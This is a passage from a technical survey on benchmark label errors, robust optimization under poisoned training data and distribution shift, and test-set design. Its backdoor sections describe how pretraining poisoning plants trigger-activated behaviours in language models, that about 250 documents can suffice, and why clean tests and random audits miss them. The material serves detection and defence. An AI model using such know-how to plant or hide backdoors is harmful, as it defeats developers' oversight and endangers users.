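Learnable errors occur in practice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited the standard benchmark for classifying scanned documents, which has 400,000 pages in 16 categories. Seven annotators checked every page over about two years. About 10.5% of the labels were faulty: 5.2% of pages fitted no category, 3.8% belonged in a different one and 1.5% fitted several. The rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters.

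The labeling errors also follow patterns. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the annotators moved to another category, 84% were memos. The original release never defined its categories, and the same confusions recur in the training, validation and test data, so a model can learn them and be marked correct for repeating them. The test set contains 54 copies of a page with only a notice that the image is not available online, and 43 of them are labeled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified every copy as an advertisement.

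The best reported accuracy on this benchmark is 98.8%, but 3.8% of the labels in the whole collection are wrong. If the test set has the same share of wrong labels, a model that put every page in its right category would score at most about 96%, and the leading model must have reproduced wrong labels on at least 2.6% of the test pages. It may have memorized some of these labels, because 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data.

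Automatic checks are weak at catching such errors. A common method flags a label when a trained model confidently predicts a different one, but a model trained on the same mistakes confidently predicts the wrong label too. Checking a random sample by hand worked much better. Larson and colleagues had earlier examined 1,000 training pages from each category, and the full review found an error rate less than one percentage point higher than the rate in their sample.

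Label errors are common elsewhere, though often less harmful to rankings. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular datasets and paid workers to check them. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits (MNIST) to about 10% for quick drawings. The workers confirmed errors in 6% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When experts also examined images that the algorithm had not flagged, the estimate rose to nearly 20%, although many of those images had more than one suitable label.

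Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. There, the large model NASNet fell from first place with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models pick up systematic labelling mistakes more readily. The selection of images may explain part of the reversal, because the algorithm that flagged images and proposed corrections used predictions from ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18.

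A more recent audit, *SALUS* (2026), raises the same concern about BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. Systems whose scores on the development set do not differ significantly still tend to rank in the same order on the hidden test set. *SALUS* proposes that shared labelling errors could explain this, but so could real differences in ability that are too small for one test to establish. A hidden test set can still contain wrong answers, even though developers cannot tune on them.

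*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that new benchmarks often copy questions from old ones, errors included. Its method flags a question if stronger models get it "wrong" more often than weaker ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% had a wrong or debatable answer, compared with 3% of the others. The method should work well for isolated mistakes, but where strong models have learned the mistakes, as with the scanned documents, they would agree with the wrong answers and the method would no longer flag those questions.

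Collecting difficult examples can also increase the rate of label errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that image test sets built from models' failures contain a disproportionate number of mislabeled images. When a label is wrong, a correct prediction counts as a failure, so the image is selected for the test set.

### Two tests for a backdoor

Even a test set with perfect labels can fail to reveal deliberate poisoning. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase. If the trigger occurs in a share q of clean inputs and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the backdoor can change the expected loss on P_clean by at most q. If q is one in ten million, a clean test set of 10,000 examples has about a 0.1% chance of containing the trigger. But once the model is in use, an attacker may be able to insert the trigger at will.

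Researchers therefore test the model on clean inputs and, separately, on inputs with the trigger. The attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the planted behaviour. Both tests are necessary. If a backdoor is supposed to make a model switch to German, a model that always answers in German has an attack success rate of 100%, but the clean test shows that it is broken rather than backdoored. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) also tests models on phrases that resemble the trigger, to see how precisely they have learned it.

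Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a clean test can miss a backdoor. They trained language models with up to 4 billion parameters, some on poisoned text, and turned them into agents that carry out computer tasks. On ordinary benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned one 58.3%. The backdoor was also hard to detect straight after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. It emerged after fine-tuning, the later stage that trains a model for its task, even though the fine-tuning data were clean. The test with the trigger should therefore use the finished model. It should also repeat each prompt many times, since some backdoors act only occasionally.

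Researchers can run this test because they planted the trigger themselves. A developer who suspects poisoning usually does not know the trigger. If the developer tests 1,000 candidate phrases and finds nothing unusual, this rules out only those phrases under the conditions of the test. The result gives no estimate for the remaining phrases, because the attacker did not choose the trigger at random from the developer's list. The developer also cannot limit the search to strange strings, since ordinary text can serve as a trigger. Testing phrases close to the trigger is not much help either, because Souly and colleagues found that similar phrases rarely set off the backdoor.

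The instructions that accompanied the training examples are worth testing, because they can become triggers by accident. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on examples of cheating at tasks, each with an instruction that asked for cheating. Developers use such instructions to keep the bad behaviour from spreading to ordinary use. In one mix, a fifth of the data were cheating examples and the rest were normal answers under a normal instruction. The resulting model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies to 15.7% of unrelated questions under the cheating instruction, compared with 4.5% under the normal instruction, which was about the same as before training. With a similar cheating instruction in different words, the rate was 9.5%, so in this case an approximate trigger would have given a warning.

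### Counts and fractions of poisoned documents

The contamination models measure an adversary's power by the fraction ε, which can be the wrong unit for backdoors in language models. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining up to that time. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so larger models were trained on far more clean text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models in all, three for each setting.

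The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the fraction fell by a factor of more than 20 with little change in the effect. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

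This is consistent with the theory of robust estimation, which guarantees that when ε is tiny, any model with a bounded loss has nearly the same expected loss on P_train and P_clean. But inputs with the trigger have almost no weight in either distribution, so a model can fail on them with little effect on either expected loss. If a developer reports that less than 0.001% of the training data is poisoned, that limits the possible damage to average performance but does not rule out a backdoor.

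Small fractions of poisoned data are also hard to find by sampling. If all documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million documents. A random check of 10,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones.

The figure of 250 applies only to a simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the full training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switches languages. Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a more complicated behaviour. In a single run at their lowest poisoning rate, 2,500 poisoned documents still left a backdoor in the finished agent, but it appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. At 200 times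 that rate, it appeared on 20%. The total amount of text stayed the same, so the number and fraction of poisoned documents rose together, and the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

The effect of model size also varies. Hu, Hu and colleagues found stronger backdoors in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, instead measured whether poisoned text makes a model favour one company over a competitor. The bias after pretraining was fairly stable across sizes, but fine-tuning on clean data removed more of it from larger models, leaving about 40% in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million. This kind of poisoning has no hidden trigger, so a clean test that includes questions about the companies can detect it.

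Clarke and colleagues found a case in which poisoned examples have a stronger effect when they make up a smaller fraction of the training data. They fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 poisoned examples that all mentioned the name Michael, and it did not learn the planted behavior of replying in German to prompts with that name. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task with other names or no name, the model replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect was zero with no poison, highest at 30% poison, and zero again when every example was poisoned.

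The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone do not show whether the habit belongs to the name or the task, because the two always occur together, and the model tends to link the habit to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name separate the two. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect in the German experiment. The pattern also appeared in a small image classifier, where a white patch in the corner was supposed to make the model read any digit as 7. For digit classes that had never carried the patch in training, adding clean images raised the patch's success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

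These experiments covered fine-tuning of small models, and nobody has shown the same effect in pretraining. They still show that training a model on only a suspicious batch of data, a natural safety check, may miss a backdoor that appears when the same batch is mixed with good data. The check therefore has to use the mixture that the final model will learn from.

The fraction of corrupted training text still helps predict general damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted larger shares of the training text without planting a backdoor, then measured perplexity on clean text (lower perplexity means better prediction). The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cεᵃ, where ε is the corrupted fraction and C and a are constants for a given model and length of training. If the loss varied smoothly around a single best model, a would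 normally be 2, and halving the contamination would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time, so a developer cannot apply one model's exponent to another.

A useful report of contamination gives the number and share of suspect examples left after filtering, and describes the clean data around them. A developer can judge the likely loss of general quality from an estimate of the share, but only tests on the finished model can show whether a particular trigger works.

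## Handling poisoned training data and a shifted target together

Sometimes the training data are poisoned and the target has also changed. A hospital might train a model on records with some false entries and then use it in a clinic with many more elderly patients. The remedies for the two problems conflict, because DRO, which addresses the changed target, gives more weight to examples with high loss, and poisoned examples often have high loss.

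Suppose a clean sample contains 80 observations of 0 and 20 of 10, and an attacker adds five observations of 100. In the target, half the values are 0 and half are 10. The learner predicts a single number under squared error, so the best prediction for the target is 5. On the clean sample, DRO with 0.4-CVaR, which minimizes the average of the worst 40% of losses, gives 5. On the poisoned sample it gives 11.9, which is further from 5 than ERM's 6.7. The added values are 4.8% of the data, but CVaR can multiply the weight of any example by up to 1/0.4 = 2.5, so they receive 11.9% of the weight.

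Dropping the five worst-fitting values and averaging the rest gives 2, which is right for the original population but too low for the target. The learner has to discard the planted 100s and still give extra weight to the genuine 10s.

### DORO

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, proposed a method that handles both problems. They had found that DRO performed poorly on large real datasets and that its accuracy was unstable during training. They traced part of the problem to outliers. In one experiment, they randomly flipped 20% of the labels in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. This hardly affected ERM, but it made two forms of DRO clearly less accurate and less stable.

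DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimization, puts a minimum inside the usual DRO objective:

$$\min_{f \in F}\ \min_{P'}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(P')}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(f(x), y)] \quad \text{subject to}\quad P_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)P' + \varepsilon N'\ \text{ for some } N'$$

The inner minimum discards a share ε of the training distribution, and the maximum then reweights what is left. If the contamination follows Huber's model with a share of at most ε, P_clean is one of the candidates for P′, so the inner problem's value is at most the model's DRO loss on P_clean. It can be lower, because discarding genuine hard examples may reduce the loss more than discarding the planted ones.

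For CVaR, training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of n training examples and compute the model's loss on each.
2. Sort the losses and discard the εn largest, rounded down to a whole number.
3. On the remaining examples, find the threshold η that gives the CVaR.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the losses above η.

If all 105 observations in the example form one batch and the rule discards five, it discards the 100s. CVaR on the remaining 100 values is then 5, as it was on the clean sample. Because step 2 rounds down, the rule with an ε of 0.5% discards nothing from a batch of fewer than 200 examples.

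Zhai and colleagues tested DORO versions of CVaR and of a related method based on the χ² divergence. They measured average and worst-group accuracy, and found that DORO generally improved the accuracy and stability of DRO. But the COMPAS test data came from the same source as the training data, so the test data may contain the same kinds of error.

The method also has a theoretical guarantee, which Li and colleagues restate for CVaR in their 2025 paper on contaminated data. If the loss is non-negative and its root mean square on P_clean is at most σ, the CVaR of the DORO solution on P_clean exceeds the lowest attainable value by at most 4σ√ε/α. With σ = 1, ε = 1% and α = 10%, this limit is 4, several times the typical size of the loss. Reducing it to 0.4 would require ε to be 0.01%.

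Li and colleagues also show that the training procedure can fail to find that solution. Their counterexample resembles the earlier case with 10,000 measurements per example, in which 1% of the examples were planted at a distance of 100, all in one direction. Suppose the learner estimates the mean using squared error and sets α = 1, which gives no protection against shift. The procedure starts from the sample mean, which the planted examples have moved by 1. Their squared distance from this starting point is 99² = 9,801, while a typical clean example has a squared distance of about 10,001. Roughly 92% of clean examples are further away than the planted ones, so the procedure discards only clean examples and stays about 1 away from the true mean. Spectral filtering would detect the planted examples.

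Even the exact DORO solution has a weaker guarantee than ordinary robust statistics when there is no shift. For estimating a mean with squared error, Li and colleagues calculate that the DORO bound implies an error of order ε^(1/4), whereas known estimators achieve ε^(3/4) under a comparable assumption. With 1% contamination (ε = 0.01), these errors are about 0.32 and 0.03, ignoring constant factors.

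Other methods have since used *DORO*'s filter. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds this filter to a Bayesian form of DRO and proves that the procedure converges if filtering removes the destabilizing effect of outliers as the sample grows.

### One radius for both problems

Another approach keeps all the data and enlarges the ambiguity set. *Understanding Simultaneous Train and Test Robustness* (Awasthi, Balakrishnan and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) assumes that P_train is within δ₁ of P_clean and P_target is within δ₂ of it. The learner does not know P_clean, so it centres the ambiguity set on P_train and uses a radius of δ₁ + δ₂.

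Let η(r) be the lowest worst-case loss that any model in F can reach over all distributions within r of P_clean:

$$\eta(r) = \min_{g \in F}\ \max_{Q:\ d(Q, P_{\text{clean}})\le r} R_Q(g)$$

The model f̂ that robust training produces then satisfies

$$\max_{Q:\ d(Q, P_{\text{clean}})\le \delta_2} R_Q(\hat f)\ \le\ \eta(2\delta_1+\delta_2)$$

The proof uses only the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two distributions is at most the sum of their distances to any third distribution.

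1. Any possible target is within δ₂ of P_clean, and P_clean is within δ₁ of P_train. Every possible target is therefore within δ₁ + δ₂ of P_train, inside the training ball. The worst loss of f̂ over the possible targets is at most its worst loss over the training ball.
2. Robust training chose f̂ because its worst loss over the training ball is the lowest in F. Any other model g has a worst loss there that is at least as high.
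3. Every distribution in the training ball is within (δ₁ + δ₂) + δ₁ = 2δ₁ + δ₂ of P_clean. The worst loss of g over the training ball is therefore at most its worst loss over this larger ball around P_clean.
4. Let g be the best model for the larger ball. Its worst loss there is η(2δ₁ + δ₂), so f̂ cannot do worse than this on any possible target.

Suppose we evaluate two linear models with absolute error. Their worst-case loss in a Wasserstein ball is the average loss plus the radius times the norm of the parameters. Model X has a clean loss of 0.10 and a norm of 2, and model Y has a clean loss of 0.25 and a norm of 0.5. Let δ₁ be 0.05 and δ₂ be 0.08.

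| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over possible targets (radius 0.08 around P_clean) | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Worst case at radius 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 0.18 around P_clean | 0.46 | 0.34 |

The guarantee is the lower figure in the bottom row, 0.34. Suppose contamination raises the losses on P_train as far as the distance allows, to 0.20 for X and 0.275 for Y. Robust training with radius 0.13 then picks Y, because 0.275 + 0.065 = 0.34 is lower than X's 0.20 + 0.26 = 0.46. Y's loss on any possible target is at most 0.29, which is within the guarantee. X's loss would have been at most 0.26, so contamination has raised the worst case by 0.03.

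The theorem assumes that the learner knows P_train exactly, so it ignores sampling error. It also assumes that the learner can solve the min-max problem. Awasthi and colleagues point out that the general method may need too much data or computation to be practical.

Another limit is that the same distance has to measure both the contamination and the shift. In Wasserstein distance, a few extreme values make δ₁ large. The five 100s put P_train 4.7 away from P_clean, even though the genuine values are only 10 apart. The guarantee then applies to a ball with a radius of more than 9.3, which includes almost any mixture of 0s and 10s.

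δ₁ is small in total variation distance, at 0.048, but when the loss is the error rate, robust training picks the same model as ERM, as it does with divergence balls. The worst-case error is the ordinary error plus the radius, capped at 100%. Suppose the best clean error is 4%, δ₁ is 2% and δ₂ is 5%. ERM's error is then at most 4% + 2 × 2% + 5% = 13% on any possible target, and no model can guarantee less than 9%. With an unbounded loss such as squared error, the worst case over a total variation ball can be infinite for every model.

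Awasthi and colleagues found efficient algorithms for special cases in which every example can move by at most a fixed distance. For estimating a mean, their objective is the average squared error plus 2(δ₁ + δ₂) times the average absolute error, which pulls the answer from the mean towards the median. On the poisoned sample, each unit of δ₁ + δ₂ lowers the answer by about 0.5 from ERM's 6.7, whereas CVaR raised it to 11.9. Whether protection against shift increases the influence of outliers therefore depends on what the opponent may do. They also have an efficient algorithm for linear classifiers when the clean inputs are normally distributed. A version with an outlier-removal step also tolerates arbitrary contamination if the contaminated share is at most a constant times the error of the best robust classifier.

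### Outlier-robust Wasserstein DRO

*Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) handles outliers by changing the distance. The new distance is the Wasserstein distance computed after removing the fraction ε of the data that contributes most to it. With an ε of 5%, the distance between the clean and poisoned samples falls from 4.7 to 0.

They assume that the training data have changed in two ways. Every example may have moved a little, with a total Wasserstein distance of at most ρ, and an opponent may then have replaced up to a share ε of the data with anything. The learner minimizes the worst loss over the distributions that could have been P_clean, which are those with limited variance that lie within ρ of P_train by the new distance. The variance limit is necessary because the opponent could otherwise put a share ε of the weight on arbitrarily extreme values.

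If the variance is at most 1 in every direction and the loss of the best model changes by at most L per unit of distance, the excess loss on P_clean is at most about

$$L\left(\rho + \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\right)$$

where d is the number of dimensions. Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. With 1% contamination, √(dε) is 1 for 100 dimensions and 10 for 10,000. But if the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the measurements, k replaces d. In ordinary linear regression the loss depends only on the prediction error, so k is 1 and the term is 0.1.

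To make the problem solvable, the method first computes a trimmed mean of each measurement, which gives a rough centre for the clean data. It then limits the average squared distance from that centre instead of the variance. For losses such as the absolute error, the problem becomes convex and standard software can solve it. A version that keeps the better dependence on k finds the centre by spectral filtering, but it allows only added outliers.

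The main experiment was a linear regression with ten dimensions and between 10 and 100 training examples. Clean labels followed a noiseless linear rule. The contamination shifted 90% of the labels by 0.1. In the other 10% of examples, it multiplied the inputs by eight and gave them labels with a slope in the wrong direction. Averaged over 20 runs, the method had low excess loss with an outlier allowance of 10%, the true fraction, and with an allowance of 20%. The larger allowance was fairly safe here because every clean example followed the same rule, so there was no minority with a different relation between input and label.

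Nietert and colleagues measured loss on the clean distribution, which is also the one their guarantee covers. They therefore showed resistance to two kinds of corruption in the training data, but did not test a target that had shifted separately. To get the full guarantee, a user needs to know ρ and either ε or the clean variance, at least roughly. Upper bounds on all of them are enough for a weaker guarantee.

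Li and colleagues object that the method is poorly suited to poisoned training data. They show that without the variance limit, the objective becomes CVaR as the radius shrinks to zero, and CVaR gives extra weight to outliers. They regard the variance limit as an aid to computation, but Nietert and colleagues include a restriction on the clean distribution in their original objective and call it necessary. The objection therefore applies mainly when nobody knows how much the clean data vary. The dependence on dimension is a stronger objection for losses that use many features at once.

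### DRO under strong contamination

Li and colleagues treat contamination and shift as separate steps, as in the chain from P_clean to P_target. They allow strong contamination of a share ε of the sample and assume the target lies within a Wasserstein distance ρ of P_clean. They propose checking that any method of this kind reduces to ordinary robust learning when there is no shift and to ordinary DRO when there is no contamination.

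The method covers linear models with convex losses that grow no faster than a constant ζ times the score, such as the logistic, hinge and absolute losses, and it allows only the inputs to shift, with labels held fixed. The robust objective is then the expected loss on P_clean plus the usual norm penalty, ρζ‖w‖, where w are the model's parameters.

The penalty depends only on the model, so the adversary cannot affect it. The remaining problem is to minimize an average over clean data using only contaminated data, which robust statistics can handle.

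The algorithm gives each training example a number called a slope, which describes how fast its loss changes with the model's score. It then repeats four steps:

1. Multiply each input by its slope, adjusted for how the slopes have recently changed.
2. Estimate the mean of the resulting vectors by spectral filtering. An ordinary learner would use the plain average.
3. Update the model using this estimate and the penalty.
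4. Update each example's slope using its original, possibly corrupted, data.

The final model is a weighted average of the models from all rounds. In step 4, a corrupted example affects only its own slope, so the number of corrupted vectors in step 2 never grows. Because the slopes also stay within a fixed limit, filtering works in every round.

If the clean inputs have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, the model's worst-case loss over the ball exceeds the lowest attainable value by an amount of order

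$$\sigma\,\zeta\,\|w^*\|\,\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where w* is the best model. Neither the radius nor the number of dimensions appears in this error, although the required sample grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. With σ = ζ = 1, ‖w*‖ = 2 and ε = 1%, the error is 0.2 apart from a constant factor. Reducing the contamination to a quarter would halve it.

Li and colleagues describe this as the first efficient algorithm with a rigorous guarantee for both problems together. Awasthi and colleagues already had one for linear classifiers, but theirs requires normally distributed inputs, while the newer one requires only limited variance. Neither result covers neural networks. Neither paper reports experiments, so it is unclear how large the constants are or how the algorithms behave on real data.

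### An experiment with two factors

To test a claim of robustness to both problems, a developer needs to vary them independently. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside test examples with checked labels before contaminating anything.
2. Make a poisoned copy of the training set and keep the clean original.
3. Make a second test set that represents the shifted target, also with checked labels.
4. Train every method on both training sets, and measure each model on both test sets.

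We can calculate the expected squared errors exactly for the sample of 0s and 10s. The lowest attainable error is 16 for the original population, which has 20% 10s, and 25 for the shifted target, which has 50%.

| Method | Clean training, original target | Clean training, shifted target | Poisoned training, original target | Poisoned training, shifted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.0 | 34.0 | 37.8 | 27.8 |
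| CVaR | 25.0 | 25.0 | 114.1 | 72.7 |
| Drop five, then ERM | 16.2 | 36.7 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Drop five, then CVaR | 19.8 | 26.1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

A developer who shifted only the target would choose plain CVaR, which has the lowest loss in the second column, but its loss on that target nearly triples when the training data is poisoned. A developer who poisoned only the training data would choose dropping and ERM, which has a loss of 16 on the original target, and would not see that the loss rises to 34 on the shifted target. Each experiment supports a claim about the factor it varied, with the other held fixed.

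Running only the last column would also be misleading. ERM has a loss of 27.8 there, lower than its loss of 34 on the same target after clean training, because the planted 100s happened to pull its prediction towards the target. The same poison raised its loss on the original target from 16 to 37.8. With all four results, the developer can see that the two effects partly cancelled and that ERM did not resist either.

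If the test set were also poisoned, the results would not measure either kind of robustness. If the training set also contained target examples, for instance because the developer added them, the experiment would no longer test how the model performs on a target it has not seen.

Experiments should include more than one pattern of poison, because random label flips, wrong labels concentrated in one group, and planted examples with ordinary losses can affect the same method very differently. The last kind is important for DORO, because an attacker who knows that the filter removes high-loss examples can plant examples with losses below the cut-off. Each combination should be repeated with new random draws of the training data and the poison, and all models should be tested on the same examples.

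### When the outlier allowance is too large

A filter set to remove more outliers than the data contain must also remove genuine examples, and the genuine examples with the highest losses often belong to a minority. In the poisoned sample, such a filter would remove the 100s first and then the 10s.

| Examples dropped before CVaR | Prediction | Loss on original target | Loss on shifted target |
|---|---|---|---|
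| 0 | 11.9 | 114.1 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 16.6 | 29.9 |
| 25 | 0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |

Dropping 25 examples removes every 10, which raises the loss on the shifted target from 25 to 50 but lowers the loss on the original target from 25 to 20. A developer who tested only on clean data from the original population would therefore see deleting the minority as an improvement. Of the four settings in the table, that developer would choose to drop 15 examples, although dropping 5 is best for the shifted target.

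The margin can be small in real data. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, Zhai and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy peaked at an allowance of 0.5%. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data. If there were no outliers and all the discarded examples came from that group, an allowance of 0.5% would remove more than 60% of the group, and an allowance of 0.8% could remove all of it.

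The developer can choose a starting allowance by re-labelling a random sample to estimate the contamination. The developer should record which examples the filter discards and have experts check some of them. If most have correct labels, or if one group loses a much larger share of its examples than the others, the allowance is probably too large. When group membership is unknown, the developer can still compare several allowances on a clean test set with a high proportion of rare kinds of example.

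## Building the test set and tuning without it

Comparing outlier allowances, radii or objectives requires a test set that represents the target. In the worked examples the target was known exactly, but a developer with a real target has to sample it. The developer also has to use other data to choose the allowances and radii, because a test set used to make those choices no longer gives a fair measurement.

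### Five steps

1. Write down the population, place and period in which people will use the model.
2. Draw examples at random from that population, and label them by the rule that defines a right answer there.
3. Count the examples in each group that matters, and collect more where there are too few.
4. Fix the metric and list the models it will compare.
5. Lock the set until all of those models are final.

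The description in step 1 should be specific enough to show which existing data do not fit it. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US e-commerce company whose model for predicting which customers would leave failed on customers acquired after a marketing campaign. A test set of "our customers" from before the campaign would have contained none of these new customers. With the description "customers who join in the next twelve months", the developer would have seen that no existing data matched. When no existing data match, the most recent customers are usually the best substitute.

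In step 2, examples from the same patient, device or document template should go on one side of the split. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising the patient, device or template. Annotators should not see the models' predictions, because seeing a prediction tends to bias their labels towards it.

For step 3, the standard error of an accuracy a measured on n examples is √(a(1 − a)/n). If a model is 90% accurate on a group, 225 examples give a standard error of 2 percentage points. A random sample would need 22,500 examples to include that many from a group that makes up 1% of the target. It takes fewer examples to sample each group separately and then weight the group accuracies by each group's share of the target.

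Comparing two models takes fewer examples if both are tested on the same ones, because only the examples on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 400 examples, and model A is right on 20 and model B on the other 10. A leads by 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. If each model had its own sample of 400 and both were about 90% accurate, the standard error would be about 2.1 points.

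If the developer knows each group's share of the target distribution, the natural metric is average accuracy weighted by those shares. If the shares are unknown, or if no group should get poor service, the usual choice is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the predefined group where the model does worst. Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be too low when there are many small groups, because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. With ten groups of 100 examples and a true accuracy of 90% on each, the lowest measured accuracy is about 85% on average.

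Worst-group accuracy can also rise while precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, falls. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model finds 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms, and another finds 45 and raises 150. The second model has higher accuracy on its worse class (84%, compared with 60% for the first) but lower precision (23%, compared with 60%). If false alarms lead to surgery, the second model may be the worse one. The developer should decide how much false alarms matter before seeing any scores.

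Locking the set means storing it where the people who train the models cannot query it, and logging every use.

### Waterbirds as a worked case

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds data by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so they could choose how often each kind of bird appeared on each background. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird is on the expected background.

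| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

The test set has 5,794 images, with half of each kind of bird on land and half on water, so it matches a target distribution in which the background carries no information about the bird. The standard errors that Sagawa and colleagues report imply that roughly 640 of the test images show waterbirds on land. A test set of the same size with the training proportions would have had about 68. At 90% accuracy on that group, the standard error would be 3.6 percentage points with 68 images, compared with 1.2 with 640.

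The usual "average accuracy" on Waterbirds is not the plain average over these test images. Sagawa and colleagues measure accuracy on each group in the test set and then weight the groups by their training shares. Suppose a model is right on 99% of landbirds on land, 95% of waterbirds on water, 80% of landbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land. The reweighted average is

$$0.730 \times 99 + 0.220 \times 95 + 0.038 \times 80 + 0.012 \times 60 \approx 97\%$$

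The plain average over the test images would be about 87% if waterbirds are as common there as in training. The 97% figure is an estimate of performance on P_train, even though it comes from a test set with a different mix.

The following results are for a standard image network. Regularization is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here it was either a strong penalty on large parameters or early stopping after a single pass through the data.

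| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found for each method | 97.0% | 63.7% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

With standard regularization, both methods fit every training image, so group DRO had almost no loss left to reduce. It still did better than ERM on Waterbirds, but the two tied at 41.1% on CelebA. Under a strong penalty, neither method could fit every training image. ERM fit the smallest groups poorly and got only 35.7% of its worst group right even in training, while group DRO got 97.5%.

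In the last row, ERM leads by 3.5 points on average accuracy but trails by 27.7 points on worst-group accuracy, so a random hold-out would have favoured ERM.

The middle rows show why each method needs its own tuning. The strong penalty helped group DRO but lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. With that penalty on both methods, group DRO would appear to lead by 63 points, and with early stopping on both, by 79. The lead is 28 points when each method has its best settings.

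Simpler alternatives belong in the comparison too. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on equal numbers of examples from each group, worst-group accuracy reached 88.0%, so most of the gain over ERM came from rebalancing. But on MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, rebalancing reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

Part of group DRO's final result came from one more setting, C. Small groups tend to have a larger gap between training and test loss, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to the training loss of each group of size n_g, which gives small groups more priority in training. Under the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C is too large, small groups improve but large ones get worse, so choosing C requires validation data.

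The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images and is balanced in the same way as the test set. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this is unusual, because most developers would split off part of the skewed training data. A skewed set of that size would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so each image would change accuracy on that group by 7 points. The published results therefore apply to a developer who has skewed training data but a validation set that resembles the target.

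### Test sets that fail to match

A test set can follow the written description of a target and still differ from the target. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-v2, a replication of ImageNet's test data. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images. The drop remained after adjusting for selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that an image shows its label.

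Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that most of the drop came from how the two sets were matched. Selection frequency is a noisy measure because only a few annotators judge each image. Suppose ten people judge each image, and 90% of people accept a clear image but only 50% accept a doubtful one. Doubtful images make up 10% of the old pool and 50% of the new pool. If the developer keeps only images that exactly eight people accept, about 2% of those from the old pool are doubtful, compared with 18% of those from the new pool. The new set is therefore harder, even though both sets have a measured frequency of 0.8.

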